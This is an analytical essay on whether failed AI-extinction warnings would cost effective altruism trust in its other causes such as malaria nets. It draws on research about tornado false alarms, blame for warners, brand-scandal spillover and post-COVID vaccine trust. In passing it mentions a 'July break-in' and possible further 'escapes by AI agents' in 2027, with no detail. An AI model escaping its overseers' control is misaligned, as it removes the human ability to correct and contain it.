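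| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights on which it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Students made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. The group with the fewest false alarms probably did worse because of bad advice rather than distrust, since the aid gave no warning of 11 freezes. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change how often students followed the advice.

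Researchers have read this experiment in opposite ways. LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled evidence for a cry-wolf effect in decisions about weather, and they considered the effect they found significant but moderate in size, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Others cite the experiment as evidence that the effect hardly exists, since a small cut in false alarms made no difference. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiment tested a narrow range of false-alarm rates. Even the aid that warned least was wrong more than half the time, so the experiment didn't show how students would treat an aid that was nearly always right.

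Students followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. In an earlier experiment with the same task, other students were told why the advice was worth following even though it would often prove unnecessary. Neither an arithmetical explanation nor a plain account of the long-run benefit raised their trust or improved their decisions. In another experiment, students who started with a run of bad forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. If people treat AI warnings the same way, telling them afterwards that a 10 percent risk usually doesn't materialize will help much less than telling them beforehand that the risk is 10 percent.

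### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings from the United States National Weather Service are false alarms, which it defines as warnings after which no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The share of false alarms varies by county, so researchers can test whether people respond less to warnings where it is higher.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio, roughly the typical difference between one place and another, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They got similar results when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. Tornadoes hit Birmingham, Alabama, in the severe season of 2011. Almost 80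 percent of the warnings there had been false, and a local forecaster named Spann told The Christian Science Monitor he had "no doubt" that the high ratio had killed people (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, though, and had no record of who had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes, storms and false alarms between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event, and asked how they had responded. People in counties with a higher official false alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything. The coefficients imply that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio went with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter rather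 than doing nothing.

The people who responded less did not seem to know that false alarms were common in their area. Almost 65 percent of all respondents rated the frequency of local false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although the official false alarm ratio was above half in most of the areas. After Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, people's impressions were unrelated to the official ratio and did not predict what they had done. It is hard to see how a ratio that people don't notice could change their behaviour. Perhaps they learn to ignore sirens without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some way that the survey didn't measure. Only 11 percent of the sampled phone numbers, all landlines, produced an interview, and nearly a third of the respondents were over 65. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about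 the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in the southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. They surveyed 4,162 residents in four online surveys in the summer of 2016. On average, residents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39 percent, while the true average was 87 to 88 percent. The official ratio did not predict whether they had taken action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds a little under 1 percent higher for each additional percentage point in their estimate.

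In the same surveys, nearly 58 percent of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess future warnings. Relief and gratitude rose sharply when a warning proved false, and anger did not change. These answers are about hypothetical behaviour, and people may well give the responsible answer in a survey but ignore a real warning. Still, the results make it hard to believe that an ordinary false alarm leaves most people resentful.

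### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter used deaths, Trainor and colleagues used recent behaviour, and Lim and colleagues used behaviour that people may have been recalling from long before. Other surveys measured intentions or opinions, and Sawada, Kanai and Kotani review several of them in *Socio-meteorology* (2021). Jauernic and van den Broeke surveyed 640 undergraduates and found that the odds of seeking shelter fell by nearly 1 percent for each percentage point increase in the perceived false alarm ratio, almost exactly the reverse of what Lim and colleagues found. Ripberger and colleagues connected a poor record with lower trust in the weather service and weaker intentions to respond. They found this in long-run data but detected no significant short-term effect, so people may lose trust over many false alarms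 without reacting much to the latest one.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm, so two people who remember the same warnings can report quite different numbers of false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them thought the forecasters had lied. Some respondents meant a siren test.

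People's impressions may result from their behaviour as well as cause it. People who take their families to the basement at every siren have good reason to remember the times when no tornado came, which people who ignore sirens may never find out about. That could explain why the people who reported more false alarms also reported taking more action. Trainor and colleagues also found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

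Another difficulty with the southeastern surveys is that nearly all participants lived in places with high false alarm ratios. About 30 percent came from counties where every tornado warning over the five years had been false. If people get used to false alarms once the ratio passes some point, Lim and colleagues were comparing places that were all past it. Still, chance in sampling probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ from those of Trainor and colleagues. Their margins of error allow the odds of acting to fall by at most about 6 percent for each ten-point rise in the official ratio, a third of what Trainor and colleagues estimated. So false alarms may have a real effect in some places and little or none in others.

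None of these studies shows a complete collapse of trust. If one had occurred, I would expect all of them to show it, whatever their methods.

### Why people tolerate false alarms

Part of the explanation may be that it often makes sense to obey a warning that will probably prove false. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, analyse this as a game between an authority, which receives an imperfect signal of danger and may order an evacuation, and an evacuee, who sees only the order. The evacuee should leave if

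α × (1 − *p*) × *d* ≥ *w*

where α is the probability that the danger is real given the order, *d* is the harm to somebody who stays, *p* is the chance of suffering that harm despite leaving, and *w* is the cost of leaving. If three warnings in four are false, α is 0.25. Ignoring *p*, an evacuee should then leave whenever the harm is at least four times as bad as the inconvenience. Half an hour in a basement is a small price by that standard, and it would still be small if seven warnings in eight were false.

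When a danger is rare, the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. Suppose there is a real threat on 1 percent of occasions. If the detector is right 95 percent of the time, an alarm means only a 16 percent chance of danger. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the chance is 50 percent. If an authority orders an evacuation whatever signal it gets, evacuees learn nothing about the danger from its order and have no reason to change their minds. Some critics suspect that AI warners would likewise announce doom whatever the latest model could do. A listener who believed that would have a reason to ignore them even before any deadline had passed.

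Rigos and colleagues describe a listener who already knows how reliable the authority is. Sawada and colleagues model how a community's trust might change with experience. In their simulation of flood warnings, a community's preparedness is the average of two quantities: its memory of past floods and its trust in the warning system. Memory grows when a flood does damage and otherwise fades by 2.8 percent a year, which means that it halves in about 24 years. Trust changes after each year's outcome:

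- after a correct warning, it rises by 0.1;
- after a false alarm, it falls by 0.1;
- after a flood without a warning, it falls by 0.1;
- after a year with neither a flood nor a warning, it stays the same.

In one run of the model, a string of false alarms in the 430s reduced the community's trust in the warning system. The system correctly forecast a severe flood in year 452, but the community took fewer precautions than in a version of the model without trust, so the flood did more damage. Trust also mattered more for communities behind high flood defences, because they flood so rarely that memories of past floods fade and forecasters get few chances to predict one correctly.

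Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their rule for trust, and it can be far off for tornado warnings. Under the rule, three false alarms and one correct warning would lower trust by 0.2. At that rate, a community that began with full trust of 1 would have none left after 20 warnings. Yet people in the southeastern surveys, whose warnings were false seven times in eight, still rated their tornado alerts about 65 percent accurate. For trust to hold steady with that record, one correct warning would have to make up for seven false alarms. Perhaps it does, since a correctly forecast tornado is much more memorable than a false alarm.

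People who warn of extinction have no such correct warnings to draw on. In this model, trust in them can therefore only fall or stay the same, unless people give them credit for foreseeing lesser events.

### Blame for the person who warned

A family may go to the basement every time a siren sounds and still think the forecaster is a fool, so whether people heed warnings doesn't settle what they would think of effective altruists. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) examined the warner's reputation in *Crying wolf*, which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. They mostly asked people to imagine giving a warning and to say how they expected others to judge them.

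In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would save millions of lives if the virus emerged and be wasted if it did not. Half would have to warn under their own names, and half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

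Low probabilities made this fear worse. Another 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million, which makes the expected deaths nearly equal. Those who imagined the unlikely storm worried more about blame (4.39 against 3.65) and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined. Caviola and colleagues found a similar preference among 498 elected local officials in the United States, who imagined warning of a loss of municipal revenue, but the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

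They also put the question to 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. These researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, moderate one that was equally important to prepare for (3.56 against 2.96). Some of the people best placed to warn of a 10 percent risk may therefore stay silent. Those who do speak out would then tend to be unusually confident or unusually indifferent to criticism, and the public would think the field is more certain than it is.

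Most of these figures measure the blame that people *expect*, which could be greater than the blame they would actually receive. Two of the studies by Caviola and colleagues did measure actual judgements. In one, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the risk had not materialised than if it had, even though the warner could not have known which would happen. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and it gives the fear of blame some basis. In the other, the predicted danger never came, and people found the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the original warning had stated how likely the danger was. But the participants in both studies were judging imaginary warners and had lost nothing themselves, so their judgements are weak evidence of how a minister would treat an adviser after an expensive and unpopular policy.

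The imaginary warnings also led society to pay for a vaccine it did not need. If governments largely ignore the AI warnings, there will be no such expense to resent, and a failed forecast may bring more ridicule than anger. If governments slow the industry down, many people will believe that the warners deprived them of money or medical advances.

Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to warn of a danger if others had already done so, since they would not have to take the blame alone, or if there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see. In 2026, many people are warning about AI, and they can cite incidents such as the July break-in. They are therefore less exposed to blame than someone who warned about AI in 2015.

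### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Stating a probability can protect a warner, partly because it limits how much the warner has claimed. Experiments on witnesses and advisers support this. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) gave people testimony that contained an error. The error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about that detail, and afterwards a witness who had been unsure of it could seem more credible than the confident one.

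*Confidence as an Expression of Commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) reports the same reversal with advice. Participants were more likely to follow a confident adviser than a hesitant one who gave identical advice. When the advice proved wrong, they came to trust the hesitant adviser more. Both advisers had made the same mistake, so the difference in trust was a penalty for overconfidence.

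However, the penalty depends on people finding out that the warner was wrong. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that people rated confident but inaccurate advisers low on credibility when they could see the advisers' records. When the records were unavailable or cost something to obtain, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in checking their records.

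A warner who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, but gives no date, is in much the same position as an adviser whose record nobody can see. Confidence makes the warner more persuasive, and without a date the warner may never lose credibility for being wrong. If someone gives a 20 percent chance of disaster by November 2027, anyone can check then whether it has happened. But as the calculation with Bayes' rule suggested, the low probability gives the warner's credibility some protection if there is no disaster, provided that people remember the number.

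### From tornadoes to extinction

A county in the southeastern surveys had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, each over within hours. People had many chances to learn how reliable the warnings were, yet they still misjudged them badly. They might keep even less track of an extinction warning, which may take years to resolve, but an AI false alarm could also be much more noticeable. The weather service does not announce that a tornado warning was false, whereas critics of the AI warners are already collecting quotations, and journalists will certainly remember the end of 2027. The weather service also has no serious rival, while people who lose patience with an AI warner can turn to well-known scientists who say the danger is imaginary.

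After a tornado warning, the storm passes and many people feel relieved and grateful. There may be no such moment with AI, because getting through December 2027 without a disaster would not show that the systems of 2028 were safe. Warners would have to say that the danger remained, which could sound like an excuse to people tired of warnings.

The people who described a funnel cloud that never touched down suggest a more hopeful comparison, because they saw that something real had prompted the warning. If there are further escapes by AI agents in 2027 but no catastrophe, many people may likewise regard the AI warnings as reasonable alarms about a danger that came close. More of them are likely to agree with those who thought the forecasters should not have sounded the siren if all that happens is that software gets better.

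Long political campaigns may be a closer match for AI warnings than weather warnings are. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that activists have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and of climate disaster since the 1990s, and that many people still take both seriously although the worst predictions have not come true. He called this a casual impression, and his examples include only movements that kept their credibility. They leave out Paul Ehrlich's 1970s predictions of famine, which critics still use against other forecasters. One difference is that nuclear weapons never went away, while harvests grew and the predicted famine came to seem less likely. The commenter thought the public had kept listening to warnings about AI for a similar reason, because the danger seems closer with every advance in AI's abilities.

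## When does lost trust spread from one subject to another?

Suppose 2027 passes without the AI dangers that effective altruists warned about, and many people stop believing them about AI. This would hurt the charities that hand out malaria nets only if the same people also started to doubt what effective altruists say about malaria. Researchers have studied this kind of spread of distrust among car makers, burger chains, scientific journals and vaccines.

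### How bad news about one thing damages another

Much of the research on brands uses the accessibility-diagnosticity framework, which Weingarten and Hutchinson (2016), in *Addressing the Dual-Causality Problem in Decision Biases*, credit to Feldman and Lynch. In this framework, bad news about A damages B only if A comes to mind when a person judges B (accessibility) and the person thinks the news reveals something about B (diagnosticity). Arway (2019), in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, gives the example of contaminated beef at McDonald's. Customers who assume that all burger chains buy similar beef will be wary of the other chains too, but they have less reason to avoid a salad bar.

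If A is AI warnings and B is malaria nets, the first step excludes many people. A donor who found GiveWell through a newspaper column and has never heard of effective altruism will not think about AI when deciding whether to give, but a student who heard about both at the same university club probably will.

Among people who do make the connection, whether distrust spreads depends on what they conclude. They may decide only that the movement was wrong about AI, a hard subject that other experts also get wrong, which has no bearing on malaria nets. But if they decide that its members reason badly, that would count against every cause the movement supports.

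The second conclusion may be reasonable rather than prejudiced. The philosopher Joshi points out in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that rational belief depends on a person's total evidence, and that pieces of evidence can interact in complex ways. If the AI warnings came from a habit of following strange arguments to extreme conclusions, their failure is some evidence against whatever else that habit produced.

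A simple formula combines the two steps:

average loss of trust in B = *a* × Δ*b* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *a* is the share of B's supporters who think of the AI warnings when they judge B. Δ*b* is the rise in the probability they give to effective altruists being bad reasoners. *r*₁ is the probability they give to the movement's advice about B being right if effective altruists reason well, and *r*₀ is the same probability if effective altruists reason badly.

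Suppose supporters start out 80 percent sure that effective altruists reason well. They assume that good reasoners' warnings come true as often as stated and that bad reasoners' warnings never do. If effective altruists warn of an event with a stated probability of 20 percent and it doesn't happen, Bayes' rule raises the probability these supporters assign to bad reasoning from 20 percent to about 24 percent. If the stated probability was 90 percent, it rises to about 71 percent. The effect on their trust in advice about bed nets depends on how much they were relying on the movement's judgement.

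| Supporter of malaria nets | Trust before | After a failed 20% warning | After a failed 90% warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the movement's word (*r*₁ = 90%, *r*₀ = 50%) | 82% | 80% | 61% |
| Has seen independent evidence (*r*₁ = 90%, *r*₀ = 85%) | 89% | 89% | 86% |

The table covers only supporters who think of the AI warnings. If only one supporter in ten thought of them, the largest average loss would shrink from 21 percentage points to about 2.

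The numbers are invented, but the formula suggests that some causes are much more exposed than others. Malaria nets are probably among the least exposed, because field trials by people outside the movement support them, so a donor can ignore the movement's judgement entirely. Work on farmed shrimp relies more on moral arguments that many people already find odd, and the failure of another odd argument could hurt it. Warnings about engineered pandemics may be the most exposed, since they also concern an unlikely catastrophe that has not happened, and often come from the same people.

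### Cars, sandwiches and shared names

*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) used three experiments to identify conditions under which a scandal at one brand worsens people's beliefs about competing brands and the whole product category. Similarity seems to be the main condition. According to *When do unethical brand perceptions spill over to competitors?* (Marketing Letters), unethical conduct hurts only competitors that people see as similar to the offender.

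The damage can be large. In 2015 Volkswagen was exposed for cheating on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on other German car makers' vehicles by $2,057 on average and reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6 percent. These companies had different owners, factories and engineers from Volkswagen, but they shared its country and presumably its reputation for German engineering.

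The effects of ordinary faults can spread as well. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) summarises research by Borah and Tellis on car recalls. A 1 percent increase in online complaints about one model cost a rival model about $3.8 million in monthly sales. Complaints were most likely to spread if the recalled brand dominated the market, came from the same country or shared a name with the other car. Advertisements that apologised for the fault could make things worse by drawing attention to it, as one would expect if accessibility matters.

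Effective altruism's causes share a name, so they might look like several models from one car maker. Marketing researchers have run many experiments on what happens to a brand when a company sells a disappointing new product under its name. Milberg, Cuneo and colleagues (2023) combined these experiments in a meta-analysis and found that harm to the parent brand depended on what consumers thought of the product, how well it fitted the brand's image, how broad the brand already was and how motivated the consumers were. The accessibility of information about the new product made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the two-step account, because participants have usually just read about the product, so nearly all of them have it in mind. Outside the laboratory, people differ far more in whether they think of AI when somebody mentions malaria.

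In other cases, lost trust clearly does not spread. Jared Fogle was the face of Subway's advertising for years, and in 2015 police arrested him on charges of sex with a minor and child pornography. The press covered the case heavily. Economists compared Subway's business afterward with what they would otherwise have expected, and repeatedly found no effect on how likely people were to eat there. Customers could hardly have forgotten Fogle's connection to Subway, so presumably they thought his crimes had no bearing on the sandwiches.

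A scandal can even help some competitors. When American consumers were asked about Japanese and German brands, a moral failure at one brand made them less willing to buy other brands from the same country and more willing to buy American ones. Disillusioned donors might similarly switch from a charity that effective altruists recommend to another health charity. The movement would lose their donations, but people at risk of malaria would lose less, and how much less would depend on how good the other charity was.

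Good news may not spread in the same way. *The spillover effects of positive and negative buzz on brand attitudes* covers hundreds of American brands. Bad publicity about one brand often hurt its competitors, but there was no evidence that good publicity helped them. If effective altruism worked like this, being wrong about AI could damage its other causes, but being right would not help them. However, good publicity for one competitor gives customers a reason to leave another, and malaria nets do not compete with AI safety in quite that way. A convert like Dylan Matthews, who now trusts the AI forecasters more, could also come to trust their colleagues in other causes more.

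### When people judge a member by the group

The economist Tirole argues in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993 working paper, final version 1996) that a group's past affects an innocent member because outsiders see each member's own record imperfectly. They would have no use for the group's reputation if they saw that record perfectly, but members would have no reason to behave well if outsiders saw none of it.

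In his model, a client meets a worker and offers either an important task or a safer, less valuable one. The important task pays the client *H* if the worker is honest and *D* if the worker cheats. The safer one pays *h* or *d*, and *H* > *h* > *d* > *D*. If *q* is the probability that the worker will be honest, the client should offer the important task when

*q* × (*H* − *h*) ≥ (1 − *q*) × (*d* − *D*)

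The left side is the expected gain from trusting an honest worker, and the right side is the expected loss from trusting a cheat. Some workers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who weigh the gain from cheating now against the trust they would lose later.

A client who knows of nothing against a worker still has to estimate *q*, and that estimate depends on the worker's group. If 80 percent of the group's members are honest and clients hear about a cheat's past half the time, a worker with no known offences is honest with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89 percent. If only 40 percent of the group is honest, the probability falls to about 57 percent. A worker in the less honest group may therefore lose the important task despite having done nothing wrong. But if clients heard about cheats 95 percent of the time, the two probabilities would be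 about 99 and 93 percent, and the worker's group would hardly matter.

GiveWell publishes its reasoning, so a donor who reads it is like the client who hears about nearly every offence. Someone who knows only that effective altruists recommend a charity has to judge it by the reputation of effective altruists.

Tirole also shows how a bad reputation can last. In his example, a single temporary rise in the rewards for corruption leaves a society permanently corrupt. Those who cheated have little reputation left to protect, so they go on cheating. Clients cannot tell newcomers from them and distrust everybody, so honesty isn't worthwhile for newcomers and they cheat too. This part of the model fits effective altruism badly. A missed forecast about AI gives nobody at a malaria charity a reason to do worse work, although some careful people might prefer not to work under effective altruism's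 name. The model gives good reason to expect some distrust to spread at first, but not to expect it to become permanent.

### Trusting the same person on another subject

Brands are only loosely comparable to people who give advice. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether disagreement on one subject affects trust on an unrelated one. US residents had to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps", a meaningless category that the experimenters had assigned at random. Between shapes, they answered political questions. After each answer, they saw how one of four "people", really computer programs, had responded. Two programs agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political questions and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one classified about 80 percent of the shapes correctly and the other about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

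Participants then chose whose answers to see while judging new shapes, and believed they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Ninety-seven people completed the first experiment, and 101 completed the second, which repeated it with small changes.

| Adviser | How often people chose it (experiments 1 and 2) | Rated skill with shapes, out of 100 (experiments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, right 80% of the time | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 |
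| Similar politics, right 50% of the time | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 |
| Different politics, right 80% of the time | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 |
| Different politics, right 50% of the time | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 |

Even after watching both at work, people thought the guesser who shared their politics was better with shapes than the expert who didn't. In the first experiment they also chose the guesser significantly more often, but in the second the difference in choices could have been due to chance. When people saw an answer that differed from their own, the expert with different politics changed their minds about as often as the guesser, or more often, so they did not ignore good advice entirely.

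The experiment probably exaggerates how easily distrust spreads. Marks and colleagues excluded more than a third of the participants who finished the learning stage, because they could not reliably tell which advisers agreed with them about politics. The remaining participants had all noticed the advisers' politics, so that information was almost certain to be accessible to them. The distrust also came from disagreement rather than failure. Nobody tested whether an adviser who was bad at shapes lost trust on politics, which would be closer to a failed AI forecaster advising on malaria.

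Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, found a similar bias even when they paid people for correctly judging the accuracy of nonpolitical headlines. Democrats were less swayed by accurate information if it came from Republicans.

A larger experiment tested whether a journal's political endorsement reduced trust in its science. The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed, and 0.63 lower for being unbiased, than those who read about the design. They were also less likely to ask for Nature's articles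 on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. The share who did was 37 percent among Trump supporters who read about the design and 14 percentage points lower among those who read about the endorsement.

Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations on the same two questions, roughly 15 to 25 percent as much as their trust in Nature. Zhang then showed all participants a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change, attributed to Nature, and reminded the first group of the endorsement. The endorsement made no significant difference to whether they accepted the consensus or believed that people cause climate change. Perhaps they saw no connection between the endorsement and the climate, but many had probably made up their minds about climate change long before.

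People also lost more trust when the endorsement surprised them. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who already believed Nature had made one. We would expect this if they were learning something about the journal rather than just reacting to Biden's name. By the same reasoning, people who already think effective altruists exaggerate about AI would learn little from a failed warning, and trust would fall more among people who had thought them careful.

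Biden supporters' trust in Nature rose slightly, but much less than Trump supporters' trust fell. Zhang questioned people only once, so we don't know how long these changes lasted. He also cautions that people may see Nature as representing all of science because it is so famous, and that a less famous journal might do scientists less harm. The people warning about AI may now be famous enough to represent effective altruism in the same way.

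Scientists who campaign for a policy seem to risk much less trust than a journal that endorses a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. Calling for limits on AI is more like arguing for a climate policy than endorsing a candidate, at least until one political party takes up the cause and the other attacks it.

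### Childhood vaccines after COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities made many honest but uncertain predictions, and some proved wrong. They also supported closures and vaccine requirements that many people resented. If the resulting distrust spread, it would probably affect routine childhood vaccination, because the same doctors and agencies recommend both childhood and COVID-19 vaccines.

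Vaccination did fall in the United States. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) reports that 95.2 percent of kindergartners had received their measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) doses in the 2019–20 school year, but only 92.4 percent had in 2025–26. Exemptions for religious or personal reasons rose over this period while medical exemptions did not, so parents' choices must explain at least part of the decline. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* shows lower coverage than the year before for every vaccine that states reported.

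Even if distrust from the pandemic caused the whole fall in MMR coverage, it led only about 1 in 34 of the children who would once have had the vaccine to go without it. That small share did a lot of harm because measles spreads easily once coverage drops below about 95 percent, and all but 11 states are now below that level. Charitable giving has no such threshold, so a malaria charity that lost one donation in 34 would buy roughly 3 percent fewer nets.

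Distrust from the pandemic probably did not cause the whole fall. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that the share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent in one year, while the Trump administration was pushing controversial changes to vaccine policy. This rise came about five years after the first COVID vaccines, and politicians who question childhood vaccines directly are an obvious rival explanation.

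*Changing parental perceptions to childhood immunisations during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that refusal of childhood vaccines generally increased in British surveys between 2020 and 2022. But parents became less worried about the MMR, flu and HPV vaccines, and their main concern in 2022 was the COVID vaccine for children. Attitudes to childhood vaccines worsened markedly among people who had received fewer than three COVID doses, so distrust may have spread mainly among those who doubted the COVID vaccine. The surveys did not link the recent fall in British MMR vaccination to parents' confidence in the vaccine.

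Another British study, *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on UK parents' attitudes*, found that over 90 percent of parents still considered routine vaccination important. A very small minority of focus group participants and a few questionnaire respondents had come to mistrust all vaccines, and they talked about drug companies' profits. They had inferred that the companies were dishonest, which is a reason to doubt every product a company sells. Childhood vaccination in England had also been falling since before the pandemic, so part of the later decline probably had other causes.

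*Parental hesitancy and refusal toward routine childhood vaccination* reports the most worrying figures. It surveyed parents whose children had all their routine vaccines before the pandemic, and found that 9.7 percent would refuse if they were deciding today and another 23.4 percent were hesitant. The pandemic may not explain every refusal, because nobody had asked these parents the same question beforehand and some may have been reluctant when they first agreed.

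In Finland there was little distrust to spread. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, analysed five surveys with 5,448 responses between April 2020 and March 2022. Trust in the health ministry fell early on, but trust in science and in the main scientific institutions stayed high throughout, despite two years of uncertain and changing advice from experts.

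### Oxfam and other British charities

In February 2018 The Times reported that staff of the aid charity Oxfam had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Oxfam's British branch soon told a parliamentary committee that about 7,000 regular donors had cancelled their gifts. The story stayed in the news for months and drew in other aid charities, so people could easily have lost faith in all of them.

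The 2018 Oxfam scandal seems to have done little visible harm to charities in general. In surveys for the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, average trust in charities was 5.7 out of 10 in 2016 and 5.5 in 2018. It had fallen much further between 2014 and 2016, from 6.7 to 5.7, after scandals over aggressive fundraising and the collapse of a well-known children's charity. By 2020 it had risen to 6.2. The Charities Aid Foundation estimated that British people gave £10.3 billion in 2017 and £10.1 billion in 2018, a drop of about 2 percent that could have many causes. Overseas aid charities, the ones most like Oxfam, might have lost more than these overall figures show.

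### Wrongdoing and honest mistakes

Volkswagen deceived its customers and Oxfam's staff abused their position, but an honest forecaster who turns out to be wrong has done neither. Most donors cannot check that bed nets reach the villages, so they have to trust somebody's word. Evidence of lying damages that trust directly, while a missed forecast mainly shows that the forecaster misjudged something very hard to judge. The fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, is therefore closer to the Volkswagen case than a failed AI warning would be.

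However, observers may not accept that a mistake was honest. A few of Trainor's respondents thought tornado forecasters were liars, even though forecasters make no money from tornadoes. Some AI warners work for companies whose value depends on people believing that AI will be immensely powerful. Gary Marcus accepts that they are sincere, but other people will be less charitable. If private messages showed that a well-known warner told colleagues the risk was 2 percent and told the public it was 20 percent, a failed forecast would become a scandal, and the Volkswagen figures would be more relevant.

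The experiments on politics also differ from a failed warning because neither involved a failed prediction. Trump supporters lost trust in Nature because it took the other side, and participants in the shapes experiment doubted people who disagreed with them. These results are more relevant to what would happen if AI safety became a partisan cause, which could hurt the movement's other causes even if every warning were sound.

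Car recalls and the pandemic are closer to failed AI warnings, because both usually involve mistakes rather than deceit. Distrust spread in both cases, but between things much more alike than AI and malaria. Two car models may share parts, and two vaccines may come from the same company, whereas an AI forecast and a trial of malaria nets share hardly any evidence or methods.

Effective altruism's causes may, however, share people and money, which would make lost trust more likely to spread between them. BMW could truthfully tell customers that it had nothing to do with Volkswagen, but a health charity that takes grants from Coefficient Giving, and whose staff speak at effective altruism conferences, cannot distance itself from effective altruism so easily. The brand studies probably overstate how much people could learn about the movement's other work from an honest mistake about AI, but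 they may understate how readily people would connect the two.

None of these researchers tested a failed forecast directly, though doing so would be fairly cheap. An experimenter could tell half the participants that effective altruists had predicted an AI catastrophe that never came, tell the other half something neutral, and then give everyone a few dollars to keep or donate to a malaria-net charity. Some participants in each half would see GiveWell's evidence for the charity, and the rest would see only that effective altruists recommend it. If the failed forecast reduced donations only among those who saw just the recommendation, people would be doubting the movement's judgement but still accepting evidence they could see for themselves.

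## Has trouble in one part of effective altruism hurt its other causes before?

Effective altruism has had several scandals and public quarrels since 2022. None involved a failed AI warning, but surveys and accounts from before and after them give some idea of how far trouble in one part of the movement spreads to the rest. That depends largely on how many people know the parts belong to the same movement.

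### Who has heard of effective altruism

Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often studies the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults. It estimated that 12 percent of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. That figure means little, since 8 percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When people were asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1 to 2 percent seemed to know what it was, and fewer than 1 percent clearly described one of its main ideas or named somebody connected with it. About as many people claimed to know of William MacAskill as of a fictitious person. About 6 percent claimed to know GiveWell, compared with 63 percent for Doctors Without Borders.

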